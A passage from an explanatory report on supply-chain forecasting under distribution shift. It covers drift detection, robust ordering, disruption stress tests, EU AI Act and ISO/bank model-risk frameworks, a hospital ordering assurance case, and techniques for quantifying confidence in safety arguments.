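C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + r(t) − μ₀ − k),

where r is the latest error, μ₀ its normal average and k an allowance for chance. In the example, with μ₀ = 0 and k = 15, errors averaging 30 add 15 to the sum each period and take it past a threshold of 50 in about four periods. Ordinary errors mostly leave it near zero.

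DriftGuard raises an alarm when at least three detectors agree. It then uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs, to find which inputs' contributions have changed. It retrains the worst-affected models on the last 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, choosing the period by weighing accuracy against the computation required.

The team tested DriftGuard on Walmart's M5 sales data. Since nobody knows exactly when real drift begins, they altered the records of a random 20% of products starting on a chosen day, for example by cutting demand by a fifth or tripling its variability. DriftGuard detected 97.8% of the changes, after 4.2 days on average. Forecast error rose from 4.8% of sales to 19.2% after the drift and fell to 5.7% after retraining. In the severe cases, retraining reduced it only from 21.7% to 9.8%.

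DriftGuard's average detection time of 4.2 days seems too fast unless the combined system uses looser thresholds than the separate detectors. Alone, the statistical tests needed 6 days and the error check 12, with the autoencoder in between, and a vote of three has to wait for the third detector. If DriftGuard retrains as soon as it raises the alarm, even the shortest training period of 30 days contains about 26 days from before the change. The starting accuracy is also surprising, because an average error of 1.31 units, or 4.8% of sales, implies about 27 units sold per day, and most M5 products sell far fewer. On noisier series, detection would probably take longer.

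Alam and colleagues calculated inventory costs from forecast errors using a simplified formula, not data from real operations. They estimated costs of $14.3 million a year with undetected drift and $10.6 million after retraining. They report that the saving is up to 417 times the $9,600 computing cost, although these figures give about 384. The comparison also assumes that without their system the firm would ignore the drift for a whole year. If the firm already retrained every three months, one such change a year would go uncorrected for six weeks on average, and the same formula would give a return of about 50 times the computing cost. That is still a good return, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who run the system.

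A firm can also keep several forecasting models and switch between them. In *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction*, Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2026) train software to choose among six models based on the last 35 days of demand and the models' current forecasts. Switching avoids the wait for new training data, but it helps only if one of the six suits the new conditions.

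### Ordering when the distribution may be wrong

Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the order with the lowest average cost under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. In 1958, Herbert Scarf solved the case in which the vendor knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. The order is

μ + (σ/2)(√(b/h) − √(h/b)),

which is 100 + 10 × (3 − 1/3), or about 127, with the same costs as before (b = 9 for a unit short and h = 1 for a unit left over). In the worst case, demand is about 93 in nine periods out of ten and 160 in the tenth, and the average cost is 60.

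Scarf's order is close to the order for normal demand, so not knowing the shape of the demand distribution makes little difference at this ratio of costs. It matters more when shortages are very expensive. If b is 99 times h, Scarf's rule gives an order of 198, compared with 147 for normal demand. But the rule assumes the mean is known, and if the mean rises to 130, an order of 127 covers demand in only 43% of periods.

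An ambiguity set protects against a change in mean demand only if it includes distributions with a different mean. A Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the past data. Raising every past demand value by 30, for example, produces a distribution at distance 30, so the set includes it if r is at least 30.

However, a plain Wasserstein set doesn't change the newsvendor's order, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. In the worst case, demand becomes enormous in a tiny share of periods, which adds b × r to the average cost whatever the vendor orders. With r = 30, every order becomes 270 more expensive, so 126 is still the cheapest.

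The set therefore needs a restriction. In their newsvendor tests, Li and colleagues allow only normal distributions with a fixed spread and a mean within r of the estimate. The table applies this restriction to the example.

| What the vendor assumes | Order | Average cost if the mean is 100 | Average cost if it is 130 | Service level at 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand, mean 100 | 126 | 35 | 99 | 41% |
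| Any shape, mean 100 (Scarf) | 127 | 35 | 94 | 43% |
| Normal, mean between 70 and 130 | 134 | 38 | 64 | 59% |
| Normal, mean between 100 and 130 | 143 | 44 | 44 | 74% |
| Normal demand, mean 130 | 156 | 56 | 35 | 90% |

A company that knows demand can only rise orders more and is much better protected. Ordering 143 instead of 126 costs 9 more in a normal period but saves 55 in a period of high demand, so the larger order lowers the average cost if demand is high in more than about one period in seven.

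The difficult choice is r. Li and colleagues prove that the extra cost after a shift is at most

L × (distance from the new distribution to the set) + penalty(r) + terms that don't depend on r,

where L limits how fast the cost can change with demand. A larger r reduces the first term but increases the penalty for caution, which the firm pays even if no shift occurs. Data from before the shift can't determine the right value. A planner can look at how far demand moved in earlier shocks, but the next one may be larger.

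Li and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, also considers a planner who knows that demand will rise but not by how much. It compares this approach with robust satisficing, where the planner sets a target cost τ and looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

expected cost ≤ τ + k × distance.

Robust satisficing limits how quickly costs grow as demand moves away from past data, without setting a fixed boundary on how far it can move. In a simulation, ten shops with average demand of about 20 can order in advance, move stock between shops or buy in an emergency for 30 a unit. Robust satisficing was cheaper than distributionally robust optimisation when the planner greatly underestimated the rise in demand. When the planner overestimated it, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 a unit, distributionally robust optimisation led to far too much being ordered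 and cost substantially more than having no protection. At 20 a unit, it could be the cheaper of the two methods.

The true rise in demand in this simulation was small, about 1.3 units per shop (6%) if spread evenly, so the results may not hold for a shock like the pandemic. In a separate test with two products and limited capacity, both methods favoured the product with the higher shortage cost. This backfired when demand rose mainly for the other product and the planner had overestimated the rise.

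### Disruptions too rare to forecast

Suppose a factory has a 2% chance each year of losing its main supplier, which would cost it €10 million. Keeping a second supplier would cost €300,000 a year but reduce the loss to €2 million. The expected cost is €200,000 a year without the second supplier and €340,000 with it, so a manager who looks only at averages would decide against the second supplier.

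Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share of cases, for example the worst 5%. Outages make up two-fifths of that 5%, so the CVaR is 0.4 × 10 = €4 million without the second supplier and 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = €1.1 million with it. A manager who minimises CVaR would therefore choose to have the second supplier. But if the chance of an outage were 1% instead of 2%, the CVaR without the second supplier would halve. The factory can't estimate such a small chance from its own records, because even 30 years without an outage are compatible with a rate of up to 10% a year.

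A stress test assumes that a supplier has already failed, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the failure is. According to MIT News, time-to-recover is how long a site, such as a supplier's plant, takes to return to full function, and time-to-survive is how long the supply chain can still meet demand. If a factory uses 1,000 parts a week and holds 3,000, it survives for three weeks. If its supplier needs eight weeks to recover, the factory will be 5,000 parts short. A second supplier that can immediately deliver 400 parts a week extends survival to five weeks and cuts the shortfall to 1,800.

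Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues developed this kind of test in a three-year project with Ford, which they describe in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*. Their model calculates the effect of a disruption anywhere in the supply chain. Ford used it to find previously unrecognised exposures, evaluate precautions and plan its response to disruptions, including those of unknown length. The results depend on the recovery times planners enter. If the supplier in the example needs 16 weeks instead of eight, the shortfall with a second supplier rises from 1,800 parts to 6,600.

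According to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the same concepts in February 2020 to predict that COVID-19 would force thousands of American and European plants to slow down or close in mid-March. Many did in the week of 16 March. Plants also closed that week to protect workers or because demand had fallen, which weakens the closures as evidence for the prediction. The account also comes from Simchi-Levi's current employer.

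Ford itself later lost supply when a fire on 16 September 2025 damaged the Novelis plant in Oswego, New York, its top aluminium provider for F-Series pickups, according to Claims Journal's *Ford Sees up to $2 Billion Profit Hit From Key Supplier Fire* (2025). Transport Topics' *Ford Sees Up to $2 Billion Profit Hit From Aluminum Plant Fire* reports that Ford expected to build about 100,000 fewer vehicles that year. Fortune (2025) puts the expected loss in 2025 earnings at $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion, of which Ford hoped to recover at least $1 billion in 2026.

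Ford may have known about its dependence on the plant and accepted it, so the fire doesn't show that the stress test failed. A test of this kind estimates how much an outage would cost, but not how much to spend on preventing the loss. A backup that cost $50 million a year and prevented a net loss of $1 billion per outage would pay for itself only if such outages happened more than once every 20 years on average.

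Planners can also start with a loss and work back to its causes. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) does this for losses of 5%, 20% and 50% of American copper wire imports. The larger the loss, the more likely several countries contributed to it, so a firm that tests only one failure at a time may overlook its worst cases.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which began on 28 February 2026, hit many suppliers at once. The strait carried 1.9 million barrels a day of crude oil and condensate in March, down from 16.1 million before the closure, and Qatar shipped no liquefied natural gas out of the Gulf until 10 May, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026). A country that got half its oil through the strait and lost 88% of that would use up a 90-day reserve in about 200 days. A gas buyer that depended on Qatar and held a month's supply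 would have run out around the end of March.

### When firms make the same mistake

Orders usually vary more than sales, and the variation grows from one firm to the next up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop's sales rise permanently from 100 to 110 a week. The shop keeps four weeks' demand in stock and on order, and uses last week's sales as its forecast. After the rise it orders 150 units in total, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 × 10 to reach its new target. If its wholesaler follows the same rule and treats the 150 as demand, it orders 150 + 4 × 50 = 350. When the shop's order falls to 110 the next week, the wholesaler orders nothing.

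With a forecast based on the last eight weeks, the shop would spread its extra 40 units over eight orders of 115, but it would take eight weeks to adapt fully to the rise. Frequent retraining helps a firm follow a shift more quickly but can make its orders more erratic. Sharing data avoids some of this trade-off. If the wholesaler could see that retail sales had risen only to 110, it would order 190 instead of 350.

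Shortages also distort orders. If a supplier can deliver only 80% of what its customers need and divides it in proportion to their orders, a customer who needs 100 units has a reason to order 125, since 80% of 125 is 100. If every customer does this, each still receives only 80% of what it needs, and the supplier's records overstate demand by 25%. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) includes this behavior, known as a shortage game, in a model that it applies to a simulated closure of Hormuz. The model describes demand only by its mean and variance, which suits oil better than spare parts with irregular sales.

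Firms can also make the same mistake because they use the same model, much as robotaxis with shared software can fail together. Suppose ten shops buy from one supplier and each has forecast errors with a standard deviation of 20 units. If the errors are independent, the supplier needs a safety stock of about 81 units for a 90% service level. If a shared model gives the errors a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 190 units. How similar firms' errors are in practice is an empirical question, but every firm using TimesFM-3 in the same way would have made the same mistake about interest rates.

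### Stock, second suppliers and human judgement

Extra stock protects against higher demand and late deliveries, even if nobody has noticed the problem, but it is a burden when demand falls. At one hospital, pandemic restrictions reduced medicine use by 60%, according to *Implementation of supply management strategies by the pharmacy service*. At that rate, three months' stock lasts seven and a half months, and some of it may expire. The pharmacy responded by putting fewer items out to tender at a time and holding tenders more often.

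A second supplier is better for long outages, when stock runs out, but it must be able to increase deliveries quickly and must not depend on the same port, material or region. If two suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 1%, 25 times as high. After a second fire at Oswego in November 2025, Ford (2025) and Novelis announced that Novelis would continue to use alternative sources, including its plants elsewhere and other producers. Arranging such sources before a fire takes money and time, but it avoids having to search for capacity when other customers need it too.

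Human judgement is easy to keep available and can use information that isn't in the data, such as a tariff that takes effect next month. Fildes and colleagues report that planners' judgement inevitably replaced many model forecasts early in the pandemic. However, they warn against abandoning models too soon, since some patterns, such as seasonality, may survive a crisis that changes the level of sales. They also cite research suggesting that people probably give far from optimal weights to their own judgement and to the model.

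Planners can't review everything. DriftGuard has a false positive rate of 3.2%, which would mean about 980 false alarms a day if it applied daily to each of the 30,490 M5 series. A firm therefore has to limit reviews to the changes with the most money at stake. It should also record both the model's order and the planner's so that it can check later which was closer to demand.

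## Which risk frameworks cover supply-chain models, and what do they require?

Firms that record their model's orders and their planners' changes to them usually do so voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act does not classify most forecasting and ordering models as high-risk. Laws on medicines, blood and food apply however a firm decides what to order, but they mainly cover the goods and their continued supply. The remaining frameworks are voluntary, and a firm can choose how closely to follow them.

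### What the EU AI Act covers

The Act applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list is exhaustive. It doesn't include demand forecasting or inventory optimisation. The closest entry covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry doesn't cover the supply of medicines or food, so it excludes a hospital's ordering model even if patients' lives depend on the model.

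The list does include software that assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. A medicines wholesaler could therefore face stricter rules for the model that assigns warehouse work than for the one that orders insulin. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights as well as safety explains why the work-assignment model is listed, but it does not explain why the ordering model is left out.

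Energy and water companies have to look more closely. The European Commission gives these draft examples:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the distribution of drinking water |
| Energy demand forecasts used to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
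| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |

The last example is debatable, because the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency, but counts a system as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". A forecast that can contribute to a blackout might well meet that test. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the amendment, and may have to revise the example. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

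The draft treats a system in these sectors as high-risk only if its user is a critical entity, an organisation that a member state has formally identified as providing an essential service. The same system is out of scope if any other company uses it, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out. A small water company that is not a critical entity could have equally inaccurate pressure readings, though fewer people would depend on them.

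The amendment moved the start of the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A model that its owner retrains every month would soon lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect a further delay, because the dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

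The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible, declare how accurate it is, and judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act sets no error rate, so the developer of a water-pressure model has to choose and defend one, much as the developer of a driverless car does.

### Duties on the supply itself

EU Directive 2001/83/EC on medicines requires manufacturers and distributors to ensure "appropriate and continued supplies" within the limits of their responsibilities. The EU's guidelines on good distribution practice apply more directly to an ordering model because they cover computerised systems. Before using such a system, a wholesaler should demonstrate that it achieves the desired results accurately, consistently and reproducibly. The guidelines don't specify a service level, so the wholesaler first has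 to decide what result the ordering model should achieve.

Other rules set minimum stock levels, which protect patients from a bad forecast without anyone having to assess the forecast. France generally requires manufacturers to hold at least two months' supply of medicines of major therapeutic interest, and its medicines agency can raise this to four. In the United States, manufacturers of life-supporting drugs must warn the Food and Drug Administration of an expected interruption, six months ahead where possible.

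Blood and fresh food are harder to protect because they spoil. Platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, keep for only five to seven days, so no blood bank can hold two months' supply. EU law requires blood establishments to run a quality system and control storage conditions. A regulation that applies from August 2027 will also require emergency plans and supply alerts.

Food businesses must follow HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), which requires them to identify the steps at which food can become dangerous, set a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature, and decide in advance what to do if a measurement exceeds it. An ordering model could use the same structure, but HACCP covers food safety, not stock shortages.

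Hospitals and large food wholesalers can also be critical entities under the EU directive that the Commission's draft relies on. Those that are must assess their risks, plan how to recover from disruptions and identify alternative supply chains, even if they forecast demand without software.

### What the voluntary frameworks add

ISO 31000 describes a general process in which an organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies, evaluates and treats risks, and keeps them under review. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies this process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is a free set of recommended outcomes. ISO 22301 covers business continuity, or how an organisation keeps working through a disruption.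 Outside auditors can certify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 22301.

| Framework | Validity of the model | Drift and monitoring | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Use the best available information and consider its limits | Review risks and the measures against them | Document it and keep it under review |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Treat poor data and unsuitable models as sources of risk | Review risks throughout the system's life | As in ISO 31000 |
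| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define how to verify and validate the system, and by what criteria | Monitor the system in use; the guidance mentions drift | Management must approve it |
| NIST framework | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document where this may not hold | Monitor behaviour in service | Must stay within the organisation's risk tolerance |
| ISO 22301 | No rules on models | Test continuity plans through exercises | The organisation decides how long a disruption it can tolerate |

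All five frameworks let the organisation choose its own thresholds, and none requires the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for vehicles. NIST's framework comes closest, because its use of "demonstrate" implies evidence that could be judged unconvincing.

A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model orders stock. Suppose two distributors are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The first has set a service level of 99.9% for insulin and the second 95%. Both can pass the audit by following their own procedures, although the second runs out 50 times as often. The certificate still has some value, because the second distributor had to write down its target, and a hospital choosing between the two can ask to see it.

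ISO 22301 is probably the most useful of the five against shortages, though it has no rules on models. It requires a firm to work out how long an interruption can last before its effects become unacceptable, and to plan to recover within that time. This planning complements the stress tests that Ford used, and it works whether the interruption comes from a factory fire or a forecast that was too low.

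### What a supply chain could borrow from banks

Banks have managed model risk formally for much longer, because errors in the models that approve loans and value investments can cost them a lot of money. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7 of 2011 and several other documents, including a 1997 text on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

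A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of its models and rates each one's materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what it is for. A distributor could do the same. Its model for greeting cards might need only an entry in the model inventory and an occasional check, while its model for saline would need a full review. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but the formula for safety stock belongs in the model inventory because it rests on a statistical theory.

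Banks normally validate a model before its first use. Reviewers examine its design and assumptions, then compare its outputs with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis in the guidance. After release, the bank monitors whether changes in products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. If an urgent need leaves no time for validation, the bank can limit the model's use until the review is complete. A hospital facing a sudden shortage could likewise let a new model suggest orders but not place them.

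The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. Many supply-chain teams would find influence the hardest condition to meet, since an analyst who doubts the forecast may have no power to change the order. Models bought from vendors also need validation, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The buyer can still compare the model's forecasts with actual demand.

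Aggregate risk is the risk that several models fail together because they share data or assumptions. If 200 ordering models all take their lead times from one table, an error in that table affects every product. Validating the models one at a time could miss the error.

The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas the new one leaves the frequency to the bank. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a firm that lets a language model place orders will find no specific advice in it. The agencies plan to request information on such models, according to KPMG (2026). The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, so a hospital would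 have to rate materiality by the harm to patients instead, or it might give a cheap, life-saving drug a low rating.

### An illustration: ordering a critical hospital medicine

None of these frameworks gives an example of a complete argument for an ordering model. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

A hospital uses a learned model to order noradrenaline, a drug that maintains blood pressure in intensive care patients. The wards use 100 ampoules a week on average. The model orders once a week and deliveries take a week, so each order has to cover two weeks. The weekly forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 ampoules. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation over two weeks is about 28 ampoules.

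| Part of the case | What the hospital states | What it has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance that a patient needs the drug and the hospital has none is at most 1% a year | Why 1% is acceptable, given what doctors could use instead |
| Data | Records show what the wards needed, including requests nobody could fill, and match the shelf to within 5 ampoules | The 5, through regular counts |
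| Forecast | Use over two weeks exceeds the forecast by more than 66 ampoules at most 1% of the time | The 1%, on data that played no part in training |
| Shift | Staff report planned changes, such as new intensive-care beds, in advance, and no unreported change raises use by more than 30% | The 30%, from past epidemics and changes in treatment |
| Stock floor | The model plans to keep 120 ampoules in reserve, enough for three days at 40 a day | That emergency supplies arrive within three days, and that 40 is a realistic peak |
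| Human escalation | If stock falls below the floor or the supplier cuts an order, a pharmacist takes over within four hours | The four hours, including at night and on holidays |
| Monitoring trigger | If weekly use exceeds the 90% quantile of the forecast twice in a row, a fixed rule replaces the model until someone has reviewed it | The balance between false alarms and delay |

The target for stock on hand and on order is 386 ampoules, made up of 200 for expected use, 66 for forecast errors and 120 for the floor.

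The hospital cannot prove the top claim from its own record. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, it would need 300 years without a stockout to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% a year. Even the forecast claim needs 299 separate two-week periods without an excess. That is eleven and a half years, during which intensive care changes considerably. Other hospitals could contribute data, but an influenza wave reaches many of them in the same weeks, so their records are not independent.

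The floor makes the case much less dependent on the forecast. If use rises by 30% and the forecast doesn't reflect it, two weeks' use averages 260 ampoules. Stock then falls below the floor in about 42% of weeks, which brings in the pharmacist. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of using up all 386 ampoules in any two-week period is only about four in a million. The monitoring trigger is slower and takes an average of about four and a half weeks to respond to such a rise. It would also raise a false alarm about once every two years, which seems tolerable for one medicine but would be a burden for a pharmacy that applied it to 500.

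A supplier's failure is a much bigger threat to the top claim. At normal use, 386 ampoules last less than four weeks, and some of them may still be on order from the failed supplier. If a long outage occurs once in 20 years, and the hospital can't find another source in one outage out of five, the annual risk is 5% × 20% = 1%. That uses up the entire allowance, and a perfect forecast would not reduce it. The hospital therefore has to justify these two estimates more carefully than anything about the model, although it has hardly any data on either. It could contract a second supplier that uses a different factory, then run an exercise to test whether that supplier delivers.

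The escalation rule can also fail if the pharmacist doesn't have time to respond to every alarm. If a factory closure affects 40 medicines, 40 alarms may arrive on the same morning, much as requests for remote help arrived all at once when San Francisco lost power. The safety case should state how many alarms the pharmacy can handle at once and which medicines come first.

### Which goods justify the effort?

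Suppose a case like this takes 30 working days to write and ten days a year to maintain, at €500 a day. It would cost €15,000 at the start and €5,000 a year afterwards. If stockouts of a shampoo cost a shop €300 a year in lost profit, the case would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented every stockout. For ordinary goods, the usual checks on forecast errors and a sensible safety stock are enough.

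When one model orders many products, the initial €15,000 is spread across all of them. For a million combinations of product and warehouse, as at Alibaba, it comes to 1.5 cents per combination. A retailer of that size could afford an assurance case for the model as a whole, and has reason to write one because a single faulty update could disturb every order at once. The case would need separate claims for groups such as slow sellers and promoted goods.

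Even for critical medicines, buying more stock is sometimes better than paying for a detailed analysis of the forecast. At €3 an ampoule, doubling the minimum stock of noradrenaline would cost €360, and a hospital that can afford only one measure should buy the ampoules first. Platelets and other short-lived products would expire on the shelf, so a blood bank has to rely on the forecast and on quick access to other suppliers. It therefore has much more to gain from a formal case than a hospital that can store extra stock.

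## How much confidence does an assurance case deserve?

A written assurance case like the hospital's gives a reviewer something specific to criticise, but it can still be wrong. Anyone who relies on one therefore has to judge how well its evidence supports its claim.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the argument

When a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 70%, the score reflects uncertainty about one image. A reviewer who reads that the detector finds 97% of pedestrians may still doubt that the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this second kind of doubt assurance uncertainty. High scores don't guarantee a strong safety case, and a detector that often gives low scores can still have one if its developer knows exactly how often it fails.

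Burton and Herd describe the problem as a gap between two failure rates. The rate that matters in service is

λ = Σ p(i) f(i),

where p(i) is the probability of meeting input i, and f(i) is 1 if the model violates its safety requirement on that input and 0 otherwise. The developer can only measure the average of f over a finite set of test inputs. Nobody knows p exactly for a city street, so nobody knows how far the measured rate is from the real one. The gap has four main sources:

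| Source | How it weakens the argument | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nobody can list every situation, so the team can't show that its requirements and tests are complete | A narrower operational design domain, and observations in service |
| Task | "Pedestrian" has no complete definition, and good scores on chosen metrics may not add up to safe behaviour | A simpler task, such as detecting every obstacle whether or not it is a person |
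| Data | Samples may be unrepresentative and labels wrong | Written requirements for the data, and separate training and test sets |
| Model | It may fail on new inputs or react sharply to small changes | Interpretable models, monitors and redundant systems |

The remedy for the task has a drawback, because a planner must distinguish a pedestrian, who may step into the road, from a bollard.

More testing removes only some of the doubt. If a developer tests on ten times as many images from the same streets, the confidence interval around the 97% shrinks, but the developer still doesn't know whether those streets are representative or whether anyone has identified all the conditions that affect detection. Burton and Herd take this ordering of doubts from the economist Sheila Dow and note that the later ones are increasingly hard to quantify. Monitors for out-of-distribution inputs have the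 same problem. To show that one works, the developer has to define what counts as out of distribution, collect enough of these rare inputs, and show that they cause the errors.

Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible when either the environment and task or the model's behaviour is well understood. If all three are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A neural network driving through a city seems to be such a case. Waymo's low injury rate doesn't refute them, because most of that evidence came from carrying passengers and wasn't available when the company first had to decide whether to carry them. Burton and Herd advise starting under restricted conditions and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

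### What a causal model could add

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for additions to conventional assurance that would bring AI-based systems closer to the integrity of other safety-critical systems. They say only that a combination of these additions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

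*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a related approach, the structural causal world model. This model records the conditions under which a system can operate safely, their probabilities, and how they cause one another, in a form that people and software can check. Engineers can use it to trace hazards and derive requirements.

Knowing why a detector fails helps its developer predict how often it will fail elsewhere. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians on wet roads at night, because wet roads reflect headlights, and 1% on dry ones. In the city where the developer tests it, a fifth of night-time encounters are on wet roads, so it misses 1.8% of pedestrians at night. In a city where the share is 60%, it will miss 3.4%. The developer can predict this increase if their model includes wet roads, but will expect 1.8% again if they know only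 the night-time figure.

But the causal model has to be right. Recordings may not show whether the cause is water, darkness or heavier traffic on rainy evenings, so the developer might have to film the same scene on a test road before and after wetting it. A cause that nobody thought of will be missing from the model, just as it would be from an ordinary hazard analysis. The University of York considers it an open question how to know that an AI system's internal model of the world is adequate for safety assurance.

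### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed techniques for calculating confidence in a safety claim from confidence in the evidence that supports it. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these techniques in a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*.

Five techniques use Bayesian networks, with a node for each claim or source of doubt. In one technique, confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof.

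Six of the others use Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods. A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Belief functions distinguish these cases by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After ten foggy test images, an assessor might have a belief of 0.3 that the detector is adequate, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6. After 10,000 images, the uncertainty might fall to 0.05.

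Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, put less weight on the numerical estimate of confidence. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the claim follows from its supporting claims. Then they look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might fail. For a pedestrian detector, one defeater could be that the test images contain no wheelchair users. The developer has to refute each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The reviewers estimate their confidence only after these steps, as a subjective probability that the claim is true.

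### Two tests that share a dataset

Suppose a developer claims that a detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians. A test on recorded images gives reviewers 95% confidence in this claim, and a simulator test gives them 90%, so their doubts are 5% and 10%. If the tests are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts to get 0.5%, which means a combined confidence of 99.5%.

Now suppose the developer built the simulator's scenes from the same recordings. If those recordings misrepresent the city, both tests are misleading. Call the doubt from this shared cause s, and the total doubts a and b. If the tests are otherwise independent, the combined doubt is

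s + (a − s)(b − s)/(1 − s).

With s = 4%, this is 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.06/0.96, or about 4.1%.

| Doubt from the shared dataset | Combined doubt | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent tests) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 4% | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

In the last row, the second test adds nothing because all the doubt remaining after the first comes from the recordings. With s = 4%, a hundred more tests on the same recordings couldn't bring the doubt below 4%, but one test on new recordings could.

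If two tests use the same dataset, a Bayesian network can represent it as a common cause of both results, but only if the analyst knows the tests share it. The developer should therefore record where the data behind each test came from.

Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubt about independence differently. In an example with the same 95% and 90%, they multiply the combined confidence of 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from the first item alone, so a developer could raise the figure by deleting the second item. If only independence is in doubt, confidence would still be at least 95% without it, so the result should be about 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%.

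### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway looked for similar oddities in the twelve techniques by making small changes to the inventors' examples. They found implausible results in nine. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

A common fault in techniques for calculating confidence is that good evidence for some hazards can hide missing evidence for others. If an argument covers 21 hazards, with full confidence in the treatment of 20 and none in the treatment of the last, averaging gives 95%, even though the last hazard could kill someone. Another common fault is that the result depends on how analysts divide the hazards. Multiplying confidences of 99% for each of 21 hazards gives 81%. If analysts split every hazard in two and assign 99% to each half, the result falls to 66%, although the system has not changed.

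Belief functions can also give misleading results when experts disagree. In a car version of Lotfi Zadeh's example, one expert is 99% sure that a camera caused a crash and gives the radar 1%. Another is 99% sure that it was the lidar and also gives the radar 1%. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the experts blame different sensors, so it assigns 100% belief to the radar. Other combination rules avoid this, but an analyst has to choose among them.

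Evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. Only two had any empirical assessment:

- In an experiment with 31 master's students, the technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about one step on a five-point scale, which is also roughly how much students differed from themselves when they repeated an assessment. The researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters.
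- In a survey of 21 safety experts who had seen a presentation of another technique, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. None of this measured whether it did.

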